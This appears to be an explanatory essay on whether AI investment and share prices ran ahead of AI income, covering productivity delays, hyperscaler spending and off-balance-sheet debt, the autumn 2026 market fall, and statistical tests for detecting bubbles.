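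The delay came from the factories' design. A steam engine drove a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so owners packed machines close together on several floors. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put the machines in the order the work required, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. This required a new building, and few owners would demolish a factory that still made money.

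Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) modelled this as the productivity J-curve, named after the shape of its graph. Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten workers have made something valuable, but it doesn't appear in the accounts as output. If the redesign succeeds, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 15% above where it began, but statisticians overstate the improvement because they don't count the earlier redesign as an investment.

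Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than official figures showed, because those figures left out some of the investment that went with computers and software.

Both accounts are plausible, but people can use them to excuse any disappointment. A company that wastes a tenth of its workers on a useless redesign also sees its productivity fall by 10%, and the difference shows only later, when a useful redesign raises productivity. We also can't infer how long AI will take from the delays with electricity and computing. Most office workers already have the computers and connections they need to use AI, so adopting it doesn't require a new building. Changing responsibilities, the way work is checked and customers' habits may still take years.

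### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, think the second kind of delay will dominate. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly without escaping human control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), all three now call AI transformative and expect it to improve rapidly, but still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug then has to go through years of clinical trials.

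They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, so developers can train a model on millions of such problems and reward it for right answers. Nobody can grade a research plan or a business strategy that quickly. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

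Other tests from November 2026 fit this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its ranking of general capability. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

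The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a widening gap. Many of its projects involved design, where work could satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional, so judges could not use an answer key and had to decide whether a client would accept the work. Scores on these untidy tasks still rose sixteenfold in about a year. But each project had a clear brief and a professional's version for comparison, so it was far less open-ended than research.

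People who expect the benefits to arrive quickly argue that capable AI will remove the obstacles itself. An agent that can operate existing software and follow instructions may need less reorganisation than the dynamo did, since it fits into a company much as a new employee would. Falling prices may also help. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* quotes an OpenAI manager's estimate that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months, while the same decline took almost 40 years for solar power. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many AI chief executives hold a strong version of this view and predict a century of progress within a few years.

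The best evidence for the fast view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews with staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its main estimates, that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks and that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop this from continuing over the next year. The estimate of pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

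If the estimate is right, one group of users already benefits greatly from AI. They are also the best placed to benefit, since they build the models, know how to use them, and do much of their work in code that computers can test. A hospital or a law firm has none of these advantages. The disagreement therefore depends on how much valuable work resembles Anthropic's, and on whether AI learns to do the rest without a computer to check its answers. Measuring this is becoming more difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

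### When value grows exponentially

The general model of a hype cycle assumes that expectations compound while value grows slowly. If value also compounds quickly, several of the model's conclusions change.

How long a gap lasts depends on how fast value grows. In the earlier example with invented numbers, value growing by 20% a year took three years and eight months to catch up with expectations nearly twice as high. If value doubled every year, it would catch up in less than 12 months, and an overshoot of the same size could pass before most people noticed it.

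Expectations may also stay too low for as long as the growth continues. The simple rule for prices, in which buyers repeat a fraction a of the last change and the pull towards value closes a fraction b of the gap, makes this exact. That example held value constant after one breakthrough. Now let value grow by a constant g at every step, measured in logarithms. Once the price is rising at the same rate as value, the rule becomes

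g = a·g − b·x

and solving for the gap between price and value gives

x = −(1 − a)·g / b

The gap is negative whenever a is below 1, and faster growth widens it. With a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and value growing by about 10% a step (g = 0.1), x is −0.2, so the price is 18% below value. It stays there for as long as the growth lasts, even though the same buyers overshot by 18% when value rose only once.

If value then stops growing, the price keeps rising because buyers are still repeating the last increase. It passes value in the third step and peaks about 17% above it in the sixth. In this model, steady exponential growth causes no overshoot until it ends, and the overshoot then happens without any change in the buyers' behaviour. Forecasts that kept falling short of AI's progress in 2025 and 2026 match the growth phase, but they don't rule out an overshoot if that growth stops.

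However, capability is only one part of value. Doubling the length of task a model can handle does not double a hospital's output, for the same reason that instant coding would not double a software team's. If capability compounds while benefit grows slowly, the original two-curve model still applies to the benefit, and anyone who forecasts income directly from capability will overestimate it.

Fast growth also makes small timing errors expensive. Suppose use of an AI service doubles every four months, and a company builds enough capacity for the level it expects at the end of the year. If use reaches that level a year late, the company will open with eight times the capacity it needs. With growth of 20% a year, the same delay would leave it with only 20% too much.

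## Have AI share prices and spending run ahead of AI income?

Companies build AI data centres years before they know what the centres will earn, so even strong income growth can come too late for the people who paid for them. Whether companies have spent too much depends on what customers will pay for AI over the life of the equipment. To judge whether share prices are too high, investors must also estimate how much of that money shareholders will keep.

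### What companies are spending

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), four of them (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet) together had capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived equipment and buildings, of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion in 2027 is likely. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for only about $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter.

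According to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026), the European Central Bank cites forecasts that the biggest American technology firms will have spent about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

This spending is using up the four companies' cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a bill for chip inventory. The ECB found that free cash flow had turned negative this year at most American hyperscalers.

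Negative free cash flow means that the companies now depend more on lenders. It isn't in itself a sign of overspending, since paying upfront for a long-lasting asset can use more cash than a company brings in that year.

### Who earns what

Chipmakers have earned the most so far. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, more than double that of a year earlier. It forecasts $130 billion for the next, according to CEO Magazyn Polska's *EBC ostrzega przed finansowaniem AI. 4 bln USD zobowiązań* (2026).

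Cloud companies rent out the computers that contain those chips. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes the strong cloud growth that both companies reported in October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its revenue in two years. He also thinks AWS could bring in $1 trillion a year within five to ten years.

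By Benjamin Todd's count, the model companies OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal targets for the fourth quarter. A company can miss an ambitious target and still grow quickly, but its lenders and suppliers may have planned around that target.

Adding up the revenue of all these companies would count the same money several times. Suppose customers pay a model company $100, the model company pays a cloud company $60 for computing, and the cloud company spends $40 on chips. The three companies report a combined $200 in revenue, but customers have paid only $100, which in the long run has to cover everyone's costs. Nvidia's sales therefore show that hyperscalers are buying chips, but they are little evidence of whether the hyperscalers' own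 customers will pay enough.

### What a year's spending has to earn

The income that an investment needs can be worked out in the same way as a mortgage payment. If something costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a yearly return r, the fixed yearly amount that pays for it is

yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and all split it this way, about $475 billion will go on equipment and $255 billion on buildings. If the buildings last 20 years and investors require a return of 10%, the equipment has to earn about $109 billion a year and the buildings $30 billion, a total of $139 billion a year.

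That is what must remain after electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take half of revenue (a 50% margin), the spending requires about $278 billion in revenue a year. The table shows how this figure changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Starting case: six-year equipment, 10% return, 50% margin | $278 billion |
| Equipment lasts four years | $359 billion |
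| Equipment lasts eight years | $238 billion |
| Margin of 30% | $463 billion |
| Margin of 70% | $199 billion |
| Required return of 6.58% | $243 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $332 billion |
| Revenue starts a year late | $343 billion |
| Eight years, 70% margin, 6.58% return | $145 billion |
| Four years, 30% margin, 15% return | $690 billion |

The profit margin matters most, so a price war among AI companies would do more damage than higher borrowing costs. Raising the required return from 10% to 11% adds only about 4% to the revenue needed. The ECB also warned that cheaper AI models could undermine investors' expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

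These figures cover a single year's spending, and each further year of spending raises the income required. If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the two years' spending would require about $660 billion a year in AI income in the starting case. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning would have to double almost three times to reach that.

The comparison is crude and could overstate or understate the gap between spending and income. Hyperscalers also earn money from AI through advertising and ordinary cloud services, and some of their spending has nothing to do with AI. But model companies have large costs besides computing, so their customers must pay more than the cloud companies need. Spending is far ahead of current income, and it will pay off only if income keeps growing very fast for several years. Gartner's estimate that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion in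 revenue through 2030 supports this.

### Debt on and off the books

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of profits. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected them to turn increasingly to debt, in *Financing the AI boom*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They judged the risks to financial stability moderate, and also noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied.

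Borrowing for advanced computing then grew quickly, according to US Federal Reserve estimates reported by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of this debt by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The debt's share of bonds sold by non-financial companies with good credit ratings rose from under 6% to about 31%.

Companies have also promised much larger sums that do not count as debt. A hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data centre that someone else will own, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. American accounting rules do not require the hyperscaler to record the lease until the building goes into use. In *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes one example, Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Because the investment firm Blue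 Owl Capital owned 80% of the venture that built it, the full debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The venture's bonds yielded 6.58%, the lower rate of return in the table above.

The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such commitments at eight companies in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. Alphabet's total equals more than five years of its capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

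A company gets chips, electricity or a building in return for its spending commitments, so they are not losses in themselves, but it must pay even if customers don't come. The ECB worries that earnings could disappoint just as these commitments gradually appear on balance sheets as debt, and that credit ratings would then fall.

Banks would share in any losses. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers and others involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

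### Suppliers that pay their own customers

Chipmakers and cloud companies often help pay for their customers' purchases. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, and the start-up spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. The chipmaker has made a good investment if the start-up later wins customers, but if the start-up fails, it has exchanged its chips for worthless shares.

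Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and gains on those stakes have added to their reported profits. A fall in Anthropic's value would reduce their profits. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić warned that this kind of financing makes it difficult to tell how much real demand there is.

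Chipmakers also guarantee the future value of chips that borrowers pledge as security for loans. If a chipmaker guarantees that a chip will be worth $4,000 in three years and it then sells for $1,500, the chipmaker owes the other $2,500. Used chips are most likely to become cheap when demand for computing collapses, so chipmakers would owe this money just as their sales of new chips plummeted. The Federal Reserve thinks such arrangements may leave these companies far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets show.

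### The fall in autumn 2026

American share prices set records in early October. Nvidia's market value reached about $5.7 trillion, and its shares peaked on 6 October.

The first sharp fall came on 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, leaving it 11.9% below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 9.3% and its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) lost 17.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%.

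Nvidia announced record revenue on 17 November, but investors went on selling. Lawmakers were also asking how some of the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

In the week to 20 November the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Anthropic joined the exchange that week in the largest ever initial public offering (a company's first public sale of shares). Nvidia fell 23%. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) gives the losses since the start of the year as 32.7% for Nvidia, 44.8% for CoreWeave and 48.1% for the software and cloud company Oracle.

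Prices recovered part of the loss after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. By 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record, after briefly falling more than 11% below it, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Nvidia's shares, which had nearly halved from their peak, were still about 34% below it. Someone who bought at the bottom had gained roughly a third, but someone who bought on 6 October had still lost about a third.

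AI shares fell again on 4 December. Nvidia announced that it could not file its quarterly report on time, the first such delay since 2006, and its shares dropped 7.8%. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), the company said that senior managers had failed to set an appropriate tone and had not reported relationships as its policy requires. These reasons concern the managers' conduct, not Nvidia's sales, but weak controls make investors less sure of all the company's reported figures.

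The news about OpenAI's revenue came out at about the same time. CoreWeave was down 12% an hour before the close, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). That is about 12% below its October record and slightly lower than on 5 November.

### What each cause explains

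Commentators have blamed doubts about AI's returns, high interest rates, opposition to data centres and Nvidia's own troubles.

Rising interest rates are a plausible cause of the fall in AI share prices because much of an AI company's expected profit lies far in the future. At a required return of 9%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $42 today. At 10% it is worth about $39, or 9% less. The same change lowers the value of $100 due next year by less than 1%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, a common benchmark for required returns, rose to around 5% during the autumn. High rates can therefore explain why AI shares were vulnerable, but they don't explain the worst days well.

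| Date | Nvidia shares | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −9.3% | 4.90% to 4.84% |
| 1 December | +2.5% | 4.93% to 5.05% |
| 4 December | −7.8% | 5.07% to 5.01% |

If rates had driven these moves, Nvidia would have risen when yields fell, but the two moved in the same direction on all three days. Three days are a small sample, and other news affected both markets, including a weak jobs report on 4 December that lowered yields.

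Opposition to data centres is a better explanation for the share price falls on 5 November than for the later ones. Limits on building would hurt companies that sell chips and power equipment, and their shares fell much further that day than those of the hyperscalers, which would save money by building less. But in the week to 20 November, Alphabet lost 10.3% and Meta 12.6%, as investors seem to have marked down the hyperscalers as well as their suppliers.

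Nvidia's troubles explain why its shares fell more than twice as far as the Nasdaq that week and why they jumped when Huang returned, but they can't explain most of the market's losses. Nvidia was worth roughly $3 trillion after its shares fell 23%, so the drop erased about $1 trillion, a quarter of the market's total loss. Its troubles also overlap with doubts about AI's returns. Baker argues that Huang arranged questionable financing deals that propped up the whole AI economy, and that his successor might have ended them.

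Of the four causes, only doubts about returns fit the whole pattern. The biggest losers over the year include Oracle and CoreWeave, which rely heavily on borrowed money and have no large, profitable older business to fall back on. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, is a clearer test. Its shares were up 15% in Tokyo on 4 December but ended the day down 7%, and the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the report about OpenAI's revenue. The doubts do not explain the timing, since in November Nvidia's results were strong and the spending plans had been public for weeks.

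### A bubble deflating or a passing panic?

Baker, an American economist who had been calling AI a bubble for some time, welcomed the fall. He compares a bubble to central planners pouring money into outdated factories, because both send money to the wrong places. He argues that a bubble wastes more money the longer it lasts, so it would have been better for this one to burst a year ago, but now is better than later. He expects further losses, though he thinks a partial recovery is possible.

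The accounts support this reading. Hyperscalers have nearly run out of spare cash, chipmakers finance some of their own demand, and a leading customer is behind its targets. Baker also points to Oracle's bonds, which now yield as much as junk bonds, or debt with a high risk of default. Lenders gain only their interest from a boom, so their doubts carry more weight than those of shareholders who bought at the top. Owners prefer to sell when prices are high, and the ECB saw the recent wave of large share offerings as another warning sign that the boom could be at a late stage, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

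However, a fall in share prices does not prove that they were too high before. Baker himself says that Nvidia had been selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Chinese front companies and will probably lose that business. If so, part of the fall reflects lost income, which made the company worth less. Investors who did not know about those sales had made a reasonable investment that lost money.

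The analyst Dan Ives called the fall a "panic driven sell-off" in a "perfect storm" of the elections, Huang's departure and the Federal Reserve's stance on interest rates. He thinks selling now is a mistake because AI is about to transform the economy. Income has grown alongside the spending. The ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations. The Federal Reserve found that the price of American shares relative to forecast earnings had fallen over the past year because the forecasts had risen, but it still considered prices high.

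Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year while its shares fell by a third, so investors were paying roughly two-thirds less for each dollar of sales. Either the old price was much too high, or the new one is too low, or investors think the sales won't last.

The last possibility is why good earnings at chipmakers cannot settle the argument. Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers, who are now spending nearly all their cash and borrowing more. Ives and Baker disagree about the same $115.8 billion because Ives expects customers' income from AI to catch up and Baker doesn't. Part of Ives's storm did pass when Huang returned, but the shares fell again on 4 December, partly because of the kind of news that supports Baker's view.

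The evidence for an overshoot is strongest at companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, where both lenders and shareholders have lost confidence or stand to lose the most. It is weaker for the largest hyperscalers, which could stop building and still be very profitable. Croucher sees the episode as a problem with how companies finance AI, and thinks the technology can thrive even if many of the companies that paid for it falter.

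### How lower prices could slow AI

A company's share price affects how much money it can raise to train AI models. A company worth $500 billion can raise $25 billion by selling a 5% stake. If its value halves, it has to sell 10% to raise the same amount, and its existing owners may refuse.

Lenders also become more cautious, because a company whose shares are worth less can raise less money from them if it runs into trouble. If Hyperion's owners had to pay two percentage points more interest on $27 billion of debt, they would pay about $540 million more a year. A chipmaker whose own shares have fallen also has less to invest in its customers. With less money, model companies can rent fewer chips, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Their income then grows more slowly, which makes lenders even more cautious.

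AI companies could keep expanding for years after their share prices peak, as railway companies did after 1845, because hyperscalers have already signed contracts for years of chips and buildings. Meta's leases on its shared projects do not begin until 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. A shortage of money would probably show first in plans for 2028 and later.

Some finance has already become more expensive or harder to get. Nvidia, which has backed loans for its customers' data centres, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Oracle faces yields typical of junk-rated debt. In a letter to members of the European Parliament on 6 November, before the worst week of the fall, ECB president Lagarde (2026) wrote that hyperscalers had raised their own borrowing costs by issuing so many bonds, though investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly.

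The hyperscalers' October plans also came before most of the fall, so they are weak evidence of its effect. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but because of late deliveries. Anthropic completed its record share offering in the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020, so the best-known model companies could still raise money while prices were falling.

A slowdown in building may not harm AI for long. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager at Treasury Partners, told Reuters that slower spending would free up cash at the hyperscalers and "extend the cycle over a longer time period". That could help companies with large profits from other products, but a start-up that needs new money every year might not survive the wait.

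## Can a peak be recognised before the fall?

Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October 2026, but on that day the price was just another record, and in a rising market most records are followed by higher ones. Researchers have looked for warning signs in the size of a price rise, its acceleration, and the circumstances around it. Most of their methods can at best show that a fall is likely, and only one is meant to predict the date.

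### Industries that double

Fama argued that nobody could reliably predict the declines that are supposed to follow bubbles. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama*, using data on 48 American industries from 1928 to 2012. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had also beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases the industry crashed, which they defined as a fall of 40% or more from a high point within the next two years.

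The odds rise steeply with the size of the run-up.

| Minimum rise over two years, outright and relative to the market | Number of run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14% chance of a crash. Greenwood and colleagues found similar results for 107 run-ups in 31 other countries, half of which crashed.

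Someone who bought each of the 40 American industries after its shares had doubled would have done about as well as the market. The average return was 7% in the first year and roughly zero over two years. Over those two years, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average, which offset the 46% average gain of the 19 that did not. Healthcare shares, among the 19, doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

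In the 21 industries that crashed, prices also kept rising after the run-up qualified, peaking on average six months later and 30% higher. Computer hardware shares qualified in March 1999 and rose another 113% over the next 17 months. By March 2001 they were 32% below their March 1999 level. A warning in March 1999 would therefore have been right, but anyone who acted on it would have seemed wrong for well over a year.

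Fama was therefore right about average returns, but the industries did about as well as a market that itself tended to do badly after these run-ups. Over the two years, they earned 10 percentage points less than safe government bills, compared with 21 points more in an ordinary two-year period. The shortfall is not statistically clear. Four of the 40 run-ups came just before the crash of 1929 and four came from the internet boom, so the number of separate booms is well below 40.

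Greenwood and colleagues also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. Crashes were more common when prices had become more volatile, when most of the rise had come recently, when newer companies had outperformed older ones, and when the whole market was expensive. In the industries that crashed, 34% of companies had issued a substantial amount of stock in the past year, compared with 22% in the others. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the two groups, so Nvidia's record revenue is less reassuring than it may seem.

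AI chip shares probably passed this test some time ago. Sarkar and Wells report that Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, so American chipmakers as a group very likely doubled and beat the market by the required margin. Based on past frequencies, the chance of a crash within two years was then better than even. Nvidia's shares nearly halved in autumn 2026. Whether Greenwood and colleagues' method would count this as a crash depends on the month the group first qualified and how far the other chipmakers fell.

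### Prices that speed up

A price can double steadily or in a rush, and a second family of methods looks at the difference. The best known is a test by Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*. It starts from a simple equation:

change this month = a + b × last month's level + effect of recent changes + surprise

If b is zero, the level of the price does not help predict its next move. If b is above zero, the price rises faster the higher it gets, which economists call explosive growth. For example, if b is 0.02 and the other terms are left out, a price of 50 rises by 1 in a month and a price of 100 rises by 2. Phillips and colleagues applied the test to share prices divided by dividends, so that a price that only keeps pace with dividends does not count as explosive.

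To test whether prices were explosive in June 1999, for example, a researcher fits the equation to the three years up to that month and calculates how far b lies above zero, relative to the uncertainty of the estimate. The researcher repeats this with every earlier starting date in the data and keeps the largest result. A computer then runs the same search on thousands of simulated price series with no explosive growth, to find out how large a result chance can produce. If the June 1999 result is larger than 95% of the simulated results, the month counts as explosive, and the researcher moves on to July. An episode starts with the first month that passes and ends with the next month that fails.

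The test tries many starting dates because an old crash in the data makes prices look as if they always return to normal, which can hide a new boom. It uses only information available at the time, so a central bank could run it every month.

Phillips and colleagues ran their test for bubbles on the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010. It dated the start of the boom before the October 1929 crash to November 1928, and the start of the boom before the October 1987 crash to March 1986. It dated the internet boom from July 1995, almost five years before the peak, to August 2001, more than a year after it.

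Some of the other dates are less useful as warnings. The test flagged a boom from September 1954 to April 1956, but no great crash followed. It also flagged October 2008 to April 2009, when prices were collapsing, because it detects accelerating falls as well as accelerating rises. A positive result therefore means that price movements are reinforcing themselves, not that a peak is near.

### What the tests found in AI shares

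Researchers have run tests of this kind on AI shares and disagree about the results. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) found explosive prices in the Nasdaq from December 2022 to January 2025. They also found them in six of the "Magnificent Seven" large American technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), but not in Apple. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again found clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

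Sarkar and Wells suspected that volatility produces false signs of a bubble in tests like these. They took an older version of the test, which looks for a single episode in each share, and adapted it to allow for changes in volatility over time. They applied it to the daily share prices of 12 technology and chip companies from 2018 to 2026. The table gives the clearest episodes.

| Company | Explosive episode |
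|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC (chip manufacturer) | from September 2025, still under way in spring 2026 |
| Alphabet | from October 2025, still under way in spring 2026 |
| Micron (memory chips) | from October 2025, still under way in spring 2026 |

Nvidia's dates are uncertain because another part of the same paper gives January to August 2024. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the Nasdaq as a whole had no sustained episode. For the period since 2022, the older test flagged 11 of the 12 companies, while the adapted one flagged six.

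An episode can end without the price falling. Nvidia reached $147 two months after its episode supposedly ended, and the company did not reach its highest value until October 2026. Someone who sold in November 2023, when the test first gave a signal, would have missed most of that rise.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, make a more basic objection. They simulated markets in which a new technology temporarily raises the growth of dividends and nobody pays more than shares are worth. Buyers who foresee the higher dividends pay for them in advance, so prices climb faster and faster while the technology spreads. The standard bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of these simulations. It raised one in 93% when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to prices divided by dividends.

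Their remedy is to estimate how much of a rise the technology explains and test only the rest for explosive growth. They measured how the Nasdaq moved with information technology spending, productivity and patents between 2006 and 2019, then used that relationship to predict the index for 2020 to 2025. The actual index averaged about 17% below the prediction, and they found no explosive growth in the difference. When they applied the same method to the internet boom, they found explosive growth only from December 1999 to March 2000. That result is fragile because it meets only a lenient threshold and disappears when they estimate the relationship over slightly different years.

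The AI result has a bigger weakness. Chen and colleagues estimate that each 1% rise in spending on information technology raises the predicted Nasdaq by about 2%, so if overexcited companies spend too much on AI, their overspending makes shares look cheap. They acknowledge this kind of feedback and say that their finding does not prove that speculation is absent.

Unlike Basele and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025, even when they used the standard test without any adjustment. Chen and colleagues' data start in 1975, while Basele and colleagues' start in 2017. A likely reason for the different results is that searching a longer history turns up more flukes, so the test requires stronger evidence before it reports an episode. A central bank relying on the test could have received either answer.

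Wang and Chen argue for combining several kinds of evidence and judging each part of the industry separately. In May 2026 they saw bubble-like pricing in privately owned model companies, speculative data centre projects and application companies with thin profits. They thought real revenue and high margins substantially supported the prices of the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure. The fall that autumn partly tested their diagnosis. The data centre company CoreWeave did badly, as they would have expected, but so did Nvidia, their main example of a company with real income behind its price. Nvidia's management troubles explain some of its poor performance.

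### A formula with an end date

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, and his colleagues proposed a model that does predict when a boom will end. In the model, some traders copy one another, and the risk of a crash grows as the copying spreads. Owners of the asset need faster growth to compensate them for the extra risk, as they do in a rational bubble, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. The formula for the price p at time t is

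ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m · cos[ω ln(t_c − t) − φ]

Here t_c is the critical time, when the pattern has to stop, and A is the logarithm of the price then. B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the price accelerates towards t_c.

Suppose the price at the critical time t_c is 100, B is −0.5, m is 0.5, and C is zero. Four years earlier the price is 37, and it then rises each year to 42, 49, 61 and 100, so the yearly growth rates are 14%, 17%, 23% and 65%. A price that grows by a fixed percentage can in principle grow for ever, but in Sornette's formula the growth rate rises towards infinity as t_c approaches, so the boom has to end by then, either in a crash or more quietly.

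The term with C adds swings around this path, and the swings get quicker as t_c approaches. C sets their size, ω their frequency and φ their position. To make a forecast, a researcher finds the seven numbers that best match the price so far and reads off t_c.

Unlike most researchers into bubbles, Sornette has made his forecasts in public. In July 2009 his group forecast that a boom in Chinese shares would end later that month. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of August.

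Other forecasts did worse. Sornette forecast the American market live from October 2002 to November 2004, and CXO Advisory, an investment research site, quotes him as saying that the exercise "clearly demonstrated the limits of this approximation". He had not accounted for outside influences such as the Federal Reserve's decisions and the value of the dollar.

His group then designed a stricter trial. In November 2009 it published a digital fingerprint of a set of forecasts, which fixed their content without revealing it, and six months later it released the forecasts. One was for cotton, whose price fell 12% in 30 days within the forecast window. But the group's indicators still showed a bubble afterwards, and *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) calls the outcome a partial success or a failure. The price of cotton then more than doubled, reaching a record in March 2011.

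Critics say the formula can match many rising prices that are not bubbles, because it has seven adjustable numbers and researchers can choose when the boom began. The fitted end date also normally falls after the latest observation, so if that date passes, researchers can fit the formula again and get a later one.

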